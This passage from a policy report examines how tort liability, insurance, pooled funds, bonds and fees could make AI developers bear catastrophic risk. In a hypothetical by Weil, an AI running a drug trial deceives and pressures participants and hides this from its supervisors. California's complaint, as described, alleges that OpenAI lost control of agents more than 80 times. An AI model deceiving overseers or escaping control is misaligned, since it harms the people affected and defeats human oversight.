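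| Rule | Does the developer take care? | Industries served | Earnings | Cost of care and harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 4 | $22 million | $24 million | −$2 million |
| Negligence | Yes | 4 | $22 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| Strict liability | Yes | 2 | $17 million | $8 million | $9 million |

Under negligence, a careful developer owes no damages, so it enters any industry where it can earn more than the $1 million cost of care. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $3 million in damages, so it stays out of the two industries where the agent does more harm than good. A court could in theory find the developer negligent for entering those industries, but courts rarely judge how much of an activity a company should do.

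Strict liability also rewards developers for inventing new precautions. Suppose $2 million of research would cut the remaining expected harm from $3 million to $1 million in each industry. A strictly liable developer serving two industries would do the research because it would save $4 million in expected damages. Under negligence, the developer would have no such incentive, because it already owes nothing for the remaining harm. This incentive matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

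Strict liability loses some of its advantage over negligence when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell found that limited assets reduce the care a company takes less under negligence than under strict liability.

### Activities that are dangerous even with care

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions. Driving kills many more people, but nearly everyone does it, so courts apply the negligence standard instead.

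*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI counts as an ultrahazardous activity because its safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to computer systems remains whatever the developer does. If courts treated it this way, judges and juries would not have to study the latest research to decide what careful design looks like.

Both conditions could be obstacles. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, rather than stolen data or lost money, though he thinks they might extend the doctrine. Common use is also a problem, since more than a billion people use AI. A court could avoid this problem by treating the relevant activity as the training and testing of frontier models, which only a few companies do.

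### Which harms count

If a liability standard covers only some harms, victims bear the rest. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss from people who suffered no injury or property damage, partly because such claims could multiply without limit. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a power grid, destroying $50 million of equipment and costing local businesses $950 million in sales. If the developer has to pay only for the equipment, it bears 5% of the loss, even if the cause is proven and the developer could pay for everything.

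Harm across borders also raises the question of which country's law applies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that a company in Southeast Asia builds on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. A treaty between the United States and China would help most, but he admits it may not be feasible.

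### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

No company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes making companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes an accident that the company can pay for, and the accident suggests that the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe's expected cost.

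In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each another $20 million.

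The $2 billion is the right amount only if an accident like this was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the company bear the full risk, the extra damages have to be

Extra damages = *p* × *H* / *a*

where *p* is the chance that a deployment causes the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *a* is the chance that the deployment leads to an accident the company can pay for.

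Suppose each deployment of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm from this risk is $10 million per deployment. Suppose also that one deployment in 100 leads to an accident costing $100 million. The developer must then pay $1 billion in extra damages for each accident to cover the larger risk from all 100 deployments. Per deployment, it expects to pay $1 million in compensation and $10 million in extra damages, which equals the total expected harm.

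The company must still be able to pay the damages. A company with $500 billion in assets could bear the full risk in this example if accidents happened in at least one in about 50,000 deployments. If the chance of the same catastrophe were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $10 billion per deployment. With one accident in every 100 deployments, the extra damages would then be $1 trillion, twice the company's assets, so the company could bear the full risk only if accidents happened in at least one in 50 deployments. The proposal therefore works best when the chance of catastrophe is small and accidents that give warning of it are frequent.

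### The Supreme Court's limit on punitive damages

The $1 billion is ten times the $100 million in ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a driver, and the US Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court set no fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

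A ratio of 10:1 is only just outside that range, but the Court said that when compensation is already substantial, as $100 million is, 1:1 may be the most that the Constitution allows. It also requires courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, and a developer that took reasonable care would not look very blameworthy.

| Highest ratio allowed | Extra damages per accident | Catastrophic risk the developer bears, per deployment |
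|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | $1 billion | $10 million (100%) |
| 9:1 | $900 million | $9 million (90%) |
| 1:1 | $100 million | $1 million (10%) |

The drug trial would do much worse because its ratio is 200:1. At 9:1, the extra damages would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

The Court allows punitive damages to be compared with potential as well as actual harm, which leaves some room for argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly all the victims of a global catastrophe.

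Existing law also allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil argues that state courts could drop this requirement, as could state or federal legislators by statute. A statute would still have to respect the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. A legislature might avoid that limit by collecting the money as a fine, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. The deterrent would be the same whether the money went to the victims or to the state.

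### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare* that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments can regulate frontier AI properly. According to Weil, they doubt that liability can deal with very large harms, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, that courts would adapt too slowly and that some developers would go ahead regardless of the risk.

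On innovation, Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits. This isn't quite true if the developer can't capture all the benefits. Suppose the agent's use in the third industry in the earlier example also brought $2 million of benefits to people who didn't pay for them. It would then be worth $5 million to society, more than the $4 million cost of care and harm, but a strictly liable developer would still stay out because it would lose $1 million. Weil would use subsidies in such cases. Here a subsidy of slightly over $1 million would be enough, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the harm.

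He thinks regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same gain in safety, because regulators know less than developers about how the systems work. Regulation can make companies adopt well-established precautions, but it is less good at making them look for new ones. He wants legislators to set out the liability rules in advance instead of waiting for the courts, since companies respond to what they expect to pay. He would also require developers to carry insurance, so that when they underestimate the danger, a more cautious insurer still has to agree to cover the risk.

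Weil accepts several large exceptions. He would consider direct regulation of open models and of security against hacking by foreign governments, and he concedes that his scheme fails if catastrophes are likely to come without smaller accidents first. He sees no strong reason to expect this but has little evidence against it. These exceptions could include much of the worst risk, in which case liability would be one tool among several, as his critics say.

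### Would companies prevent only the small accidents?

A company can avoid Weil's extra damages by preventing the accidents that trigger them, even if the chance of catastrophe stays the same. In the example with one accident in 100 deployments, the developer expects to pay $11 million per deployment. Suppose a $5 million filter would prevent all the accidents but not the catastrophe, and an $8 million repair would prevent both. Either would save the developer the whole $11 million, so it will buy the cheaper filter. Society will have spent $5 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm, and the catastrophe's $10 million of expected harm will remain.

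Weil's remedy is to award extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Here there would be no extra damages, because the filter is the cheapest way to prevent the accident and doesn't affect the larger risk. The developer would then owe only $1 million per deployment and buy neither the filter nor the repair. The remedy avoids wasting money on the filter but doesn't deter the catastrophe. Weil's proposal can deter catastrophes only where small and large accidents have the same causes.

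Companies might also hide accidents, and heavy damages would make this more tempting because an accident that would otherwise cost the developer $100 million would cost it $1.1 billion. A legislature could add a penalty for concealment or reduce the damages for prompt disclosure. The US government seems to have recognized a similar problem with regulatory penalties. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, President Trump's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

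### Can a jury estimate the risk?

The calculation depends on *p*, the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert estimates *p* at one in a million and another at one in 100,000, the first will recommend $1 billion in extra damages and the second $10 billion. Jurors' ordinary experience would not help them choose between the two estimates.

Weil accepts that the estimate is very hard to make, but points out that every policy on AI risk needs one, at least implicitly. A regulator deciding how strict to make a safety rule has to guess at the same number before anything has gone wrong. The jury at least knows how one system failed, and can hear experts from both sides.

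That information could be valuable, because an AI system that deceived its supervisors, as in the drug trial, is more worrying than one that misread a dosage. But a single accident gives better evidence of *a*, the chance of a small accident, than of *p*. Jurors who have just seen people suffer may also overestimate how likely a disaster was. A legislature could reduce variation between juries by having a specialist agency publish risk estimates for different kinds of failure, though this would again depend on a regulator's knowledge, which Weil doubts.

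### Open models and other people's choices

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can modify the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose terrorists do this and use the modified model to make a biological weapon. The developer may argue that the terrorists' crime and their changes to the model broke the link between its conduct and the harm. Weil thinks a developer such as Meta could still plausibly be liable.

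Liability would also affect what developers publish. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor users, block dangerous requests and fix weaknesses, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A strictly liable developer would therefore have a reason to keep its most dangerous models closed. It might also withhold models that would do a lot of good, since other people receive much of the benefit from an open model.

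### How long victims have to sue

In most American states, people have two or three years to sue for a personal injury. Many states count this time from when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it, which helps people whose illness appears decades after the exposure. Some states also have a statute of repose, a deadline that runs from the company's last act or the sale of the product, even if no one has fallen ill yet.

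*CTS v. Waldburger* (2014) shows how a statute of repose can bar a claim before the victims discover the harm. The electronics company CTS sold a former factory site in North Carolina in 1987, and people living there learned in 2009 that their well water contained toxic chemicals. The US Supreme Court held that the state's ten-year statute of repose still applied, so their right to sue had ended about twelve years before they learned of the contamination. Under such a deadline, a company can ignore any harm that takes more than ten years to appear.

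A longer deadline gives victims more time to sue, but they usually still have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their illness. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 would get a disease anyway, and exposure to a chemical raises this to 15. The chance that the chemical caused any particular case is 5 in 15, or 33%. No victim can meet the standard, so the company pays nothing for the five extra cases. If exposure raised the number to 25, the chance would be 60%, and the company could have to pay for all 25 cases, although it caused only 15. If the company instead paid each victim in proportion to the probability, it would pay the right total in both situations.

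The same difficulty could arise with AI. If AI agents increased the number of successful cyberattacks on hospitals by half, and the attackers left no trace of their methods, the chance that any given attack was due to AI would be only one in three. Old models and logs would help, but a developer has little reason to keep them for twenty years if they could be used against it. A law could require the developer to keep them, and let courts presume that any missing records would have supported the hospital's case.

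Delay also weakens deterrence because companies discount future damages. A legislature could correct this by adding interest at the company's discount rate from the date of the careless act. At 10% a year, a company that did $1 billion of harm would owe $6.7 billion after 20 years, so more companies would be unable to pay.

After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim or hear it. A smaller disaster could still destroy the legal system, or leave a government with more urgent things to do than enforce a judgment. Damages can deter a company from risking such a disaster only if it has to pay them before the disaster happens, as in Weil's proposal. Otherwise, a court order or a rule has to stop the dangerous conduct in time.

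### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration has made existing liability law a large part of its AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI policy lead, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. On 9 October the president's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

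Existing law may not cover the harm that worries people most. Stanciuc cites legal experts who point out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil warned in October that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that there might be nobody to hold liable.

Proposals in Congress would fill the gap in different ways. The Hawley–Murphy bill would hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, a standard close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold them liable even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would also make it easier for third parties to sue. A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in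 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Liability for accidents is mostly state law, so the draft's effect would depend heavily on whether the final text preserved ordinary claims in state courts.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint makes an explicit externality argument that the public should not have to pay to protect itself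 from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

The state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants court orders and civil penalties rather than compensation for Hugging Face. A court order could prevent harm before there is a victim, including harm that no company could pay for. The penalties are harder to predict because California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and the court could count violations in different ways. The maximum would be $3 million if it counted one for each of the roughly 1,200 agents, which would hardly affect OpenAI, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers.

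The European Union adopted one of the two reforms it considered. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and abandoned it in early 2025. The directive would have helped victims prove negligence by letting courts order developers to disclose evidence and presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. Without it, negligence claims still depend on the national law of each member state.

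The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of negligence, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or its representative in the EU. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The usual deadline for claims is ten years after the product goes on sale, but victims of injuries that are slow to appear have 25 years.

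The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which may excuse the AI failures that developers understand least. The directive also contains nothing like Weil's extra damages, so a developer would pay only for the harm a near miss actually did.

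### Signs that a liability rule is not deterring

A regulator, investor or legislator can look for these signs without waiting for a catastrophe:

- Companies spend no more on precautions after the rule takes effect, and their release plans don't change.
- Dangerous work moves to subsidiaries with few assets, or to countries where victims can't enforce a judgment.
- Companies report fewer accidents, but outside researchers and victims find as many as before.
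- Staff can get money to fix the faults behind small, embarrassing accidents, but not those that could cause a disaster.
- Executives refuse to pay for studies of a danger, or lawyers advise staff not to write about it.
- Victims can prove that they suffered harm, but their claims fail because they can't show whose product caused it.
- The deadline for suing is shorter than the time the harm takes to appear.
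- Fines and damages are smaller than the cost of the precaution that would have prevented the harm, even after allowing for the cases in which nobody sues.
- Experts expect the worst failures to come without smaller accidents first.

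## Making sure someone can pay: insurance, bonds, pooled funds and taxes

The threat of damages does little to deter a company that could never pay them, but the company can pay for the risk in advance. The company in the earlier AI example could not pay for $10 trillion of harm, but it could pay $6.7 billion, the present value of the expected harm. If the charge fell with the risk, halving the risk would save the company $3.4 billion, so it would buy the $1 billion precaution.

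The hard part is setting the price. Insurers, investors, rival developers, a panel of experts or a legislature could do it.

### Insurance can make a company more or less careful

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. An insurer that covers all the harm and makes no profit would charge $100 million, or $50 million if it knew the company had taken the precaution. The table shows how much the precaution would save two companies of different sizes.

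| | Company with $50 billion | Company with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | $5 million |
| Insurance at the same premium whatever the company does | Nothing | Nothing |
| Insurance with a lower premium for taking the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |

The second row shows moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss. The richer company would have bought the precaution without insurance, so insurance can only make its decision worse. The poorer company buys the precaution only if an insurer checks for it and rewards it. But it would buy insurance only if the law required it, because it expects to lose only $10 million without cover and the cheapest policy costs $50 million.

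Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can inspect a company, make it pay the first part of any loss, refuse to cover a dangerous practice, or reject a claim if the company broke the policy's safety conditions. When insurance is compulsory for an activity, a company that no insurer will cover has to change its practices or stop the activity.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these tools outweigh moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little to win customers, or helped customers hide information that could be used in court. Car insurers, one of the successes, fund an institute that rates cars for safety. Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers) that the institute stays honest because the insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong. An auditor that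 a developer chooses and pays has no such reason to be strict.

Trout expects insurance to improve safety most where companies would otherwise take far too little care. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product, so the largest gains should come from insuring against rare disasters that harm outsiders. Competing insurers have less reason to invest in safety, because an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest AI developers. Under this proposal, the law would require cover only for catastrophes. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns, because no outsider's money would be at stake. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

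Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 0.2% of the harm in the $10 trillion example. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay $20 billion themselves, so compulsory insurance would help them only through inspection and research. It would do more for start-ups, many of which a $20 billion bill would bankrupt. In 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were smaller, Trout thought they might be able to raise the money from investors but was unsure how investors would react to such a bill.

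### Insurers are backing away from AI

An insurer can easily cover 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million in a fire. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and the total will nearly always be between $80 million and $120 million, because a fire at one business doesn't make a fire at another more likely.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and the danger is a fault that would hit them all at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The insurer would have to keep about $10 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to charge about $600 million a year to cover average claims of $100 million.

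Insurers also don't have a long record of AI claims to estimate the 1% from. If ten insurers guess, the one that guesses lowest attracts the most customers, and its guess is probably too low. This is another case of the winner's curse. A cautious insurer adds a large margin or declines to insure.

Many insurers are declining to cover AI damage. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude it from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The law firm Fenwick notes that in January 2026 the body that writes the industry's standard policies introduced an exclusion for generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for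 permission but told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use it, so the number of requests may overstate how much coverage insurers are dropping.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that excluding AI from insurance policies could slow innovation and the adoption of AI. Exclusions also do little to make AI safer, because a hospital loses the same cover whether or not it tests its AI carefully. They could still lead to a better outcome if insurers then sold separate AI policies at prices that reflected the risk, and PYMNTS reports that start-ups have begun to offer them.

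The retreat mostly affects businesses that use AI and involves fairly ordinary losses. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout points out that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### How American nuclear insurance works

Insurers had a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when nobody had experience of accidents at commercial reactors. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes a reactor's operator responsible for all damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. In return, the act limits what the industry has to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers of coverage for an accident at one reactor.

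| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | Up to $500 million |
| Second | All 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | Up to $15 billion |
| Surcharge | All 95 covered reactors, up to $7.9 million each | Up to $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

A pool of companies called American Nuclear Insurers sells the first layer. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. At that price, one site's premiums would take about 450 years to cover a full payout.

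Operators pay nothing into the second layer until there is an accident. They then owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded all the layers, Congress would have to consider further compensation, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Nobody has yet needed the second layer. The most expensive accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers handled the claims well and advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

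The act is better at compensating victims than at making the responsible operator pay. After a $16.3 billion accident, a responsible operator with one reactor would owe about $166 million, or 1% of the total, the same amount as any uninvolved operator with one reactor. It would still have a strong reason to avoid the accident, because it would probably lose a reactor worth billions of dollars.

Other countries also use layers of funding. According to Tran, under the Paris Convention, a mainly European treaty, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together.

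### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say it subsidises nuclear power by sparing operators the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Act would limit liability for a similar American accident to $47.8 billion. If the damage were as great as at Fukushima, victims or taxpayers would have to bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

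The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $90 billion of damage, of which the industry would pay $16.3 billion. The expected cost of the uncovered damage is about $740,000 a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a large reactor earns. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, that expected cost would be about $74 million a year, and a reactor that looked profitable might not be worth running.

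Supporters reply that victims would get less without the act. An operator with $5 billion in assets can't pay $90 billion even if it is legally liable for that much, so bankruptcy would limit payments to less than the act does, and victims might wait years for the courts. This is a good argument for the insurance layers but a weaker one for the cap, since Congress could have required the same insurance and left operators liable for the rest.

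### A nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure that liability.

Under exclusive liability, victims can claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. Insurers can then put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy. Otherwise they would have to hold some back in case the same disaster led to claims against several companies they insure. But exclusive liability also gives a customer who could prevent a disaster less reason to do so.

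The cap keeps premiums affordable, and Trout argues that it would not make developers careless if it were well above what they could pay. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less with AI. A $200 billion cap would not change how much a start-up could lose, since it could not pay that much anyway, but a company with $500 billion in assets would have $300 billion less at stake than under unlimited liability. And if an AI system is too dangerous to be worth running, companies should do less with it.

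Such a law would need to define precisely which events it covers. Everyone can agree that a reactor has released radiation, but Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take $3 billion from each of five AI developers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes an industry pool only for recurring losses short of a catastrophe. Developers would have to buy private insurance, and the federal government would backstop the insurers for the rarest and largest losses.

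### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other developers should have to pay the rest. Many US states already have a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers pay the customers of one that has failed.

Suppose five developers have $500 billion each, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. For simplicity, assume there is no delay and courts always find the developer liable. If the developers pooled all their assets, victims could collect $2.5 trillion instead of $500 billion.

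Joint liability would also give the developers a reason to watch one another. A $1 billion precaution that halved one developer's risk would be worth only $250 million to that developer, so the developer wouldn't buy it alone. But under joint liability, a disaster at any of the five would bankrupt all of them, so the precaution would be worth $250 million to each, or $1.25 billion in total. The other four would gain by paying most of the cost, or by agreeing that every developer must take the precaution. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on standards and let outsiders audit them.

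To limit moral hazard, the developer responsible for the harm would normally have to spend everything it had before its rivals paid anything. Friedman would allow exceptions, for instance if the developer's collapse would interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. The rivals' payments could then be loans to the developer.

Joint liability has several problems. Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to how risky each developer is, but the measures he mentions, such as computing power and revenue, mostly reflect size. A large developer would therefore gain little by being careful, and might move abroad to avoid paying for a reckless rival. A government might also refuse to bankrupt its whole AI industry, and developers would expect this. In Tan's model of a race, a loss slows the leader down only if the follower doesn't share it, so joint liability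 would reduce the pressure to go first only if the developers also reached an agreement.

### An insurer that developers own

Developers could also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Their September 2026 paper, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual for AI that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research.

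Suppose five developers each put $4 billion into a mutual insurer. If one causes $10 billion of harm, the claim uses up $2 billion of each member's money. Members therefore have a reason to object if they see a rival skipping tests, and they have the expertise to tell whether those tests matter. They can demand that the rival pay a higher premium or leave. Expulsion is a serious threat only if the law requires insurance and other insurers won't offer it.

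The nuclear industry gives some grounds for optimism. Its operators insure their own plants against damage through a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once told a company's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

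Reddy suggests that the operators set up the institute partly because they would have to pay for one another's accidents, but that can't be the main reason it works. If each of the other 94 reactors had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a very large accident, an operator with one reactor would pay only about $156,000 a year on average for those accidents. Operators had more to fear from the public, because a disaster at one plant could turn people against all of them. AI developers share that fear to some extent, but an accident at one company could also send customers to its rivals.

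### The danger of collusion

Rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree to compete less. Delaying a new model by six months might give developers time to test it, or might just let them keep selling old models at a higher price. A safety standard that costs $500 million a year to meet might prevent accidents, but it would also keep out new companies. Members of a mutual might also agree on standards that are too low, since this saves all of them money until there is an accident.

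This is already disputed. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned their own safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

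Friedman thinks it probably can, because courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between rivals against the harm to competition. He would still write an explicit exemption into the law to remove doubt. A legislature could limit the exemption to test results, incidents and safety research, forbid any discussion of prices, and have a regulator attend the meetings. Trout would also let the government regulate premiums if there were only one insurer.

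### Deposits and catastrophe bonds

A company can also set aside its own money. Texas oil producers took more care when they had to provide a bond or similar cover, and Tan proposes making AI developers pay a deposit. A deposit doesn't create moral hazard, because the company's own money is at risk, but it is expensive. A developer that earns 4% on a $10 billion deposit, when it could earn 10% by investing the money in its business, gives up $600 million a year.

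A catastrophe bond uses investors' money instead. Suppose investors put $500 million into a separate fund for three years. The company pays them $20 million a year on top of the interest the fund earns. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. Otherwise they get it back. The money is set aside from the start, so the fund can pay even if the company is bankrupt by then.

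AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that these bonds could cover risks too extreme for ordinary insurance and push AI companies towards tougher safety standards. The bonds would encourage safety if investors charged careless companies more, for example $35 million a year instead of $20 million after a bad inspection. If investors didn't check how careful companies were, the bonds might make a company that could pay for the harm itself less careful.

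The bond also needs a clear definition of the disaster. An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude. An AI bond that paid out only after proof that AI had caused a pandemic might lead to years of argument.

### A fee based on expert estimates

Private money would run out long before it covered $10 trillion in losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure such risks and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If experts estimated a 0.01% chance that a model would cause a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. If better safeguards halved that chance, the fee would fall to $50 million. The government once charged nuclear operators for similar cover, but it based the fee on a reactor's power output, so operators could not lower it by being more careful.

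A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, who often know most about the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

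Score = log(actual share of experts giving the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose the experts initially think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and then study evidence about it. If it is dangerous, 60% of them will find the evidence worrying. If it is safe, 20% will. An expert who finds it worrying now thinks the model is 75% likely to be dangerous, and predicts that half of the experts will call it dangerous. An expert who doesn't find it worrying predicts that a third will.

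If the model is dangerous, 60% of honest experts will say so. That is more than either group predicted, so experts who answer "dangerous" earn a bonus. If the model is safe, only 20% will call it dangerous, which is fewer than either group predicted, so experts who answer "safe" earn the bonus. Each expert therefore does best by giving the answer they think is more likely. The government can pay the bonuses without waiting for a disaster that may never happen.

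A developer still has a reason to lie, because a $50 million cut in its fee is worth more than a small bonus. Trout's main remedy is to ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Most of the experts would also have to be independent, because experts earn more by answering honestly only if they expect most of the others to do the same. Trout would fine developers for colluding and reward people who reported it.

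The method can't correct an error that most experts share. It rewards them for saying what they believe, so if the available evidence misleads them, the fee will be wrong.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up their contributions, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, to reach

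Total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. Projects that help many developers therefore get the most public money, which makes sense because each developer ignores the benefit to the others when deciding what to give. But a developer could exploit the formula by splitting its gift into four donations from companies it secretly controls, so the government would have to check who the donors were.

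If a disaster killed everyone, the government couldn't pay any claims. A fee that developers pay the government to cover that risk is therefore a tax, but it can still make them more careful.

### Rehearsing a disaster on paper

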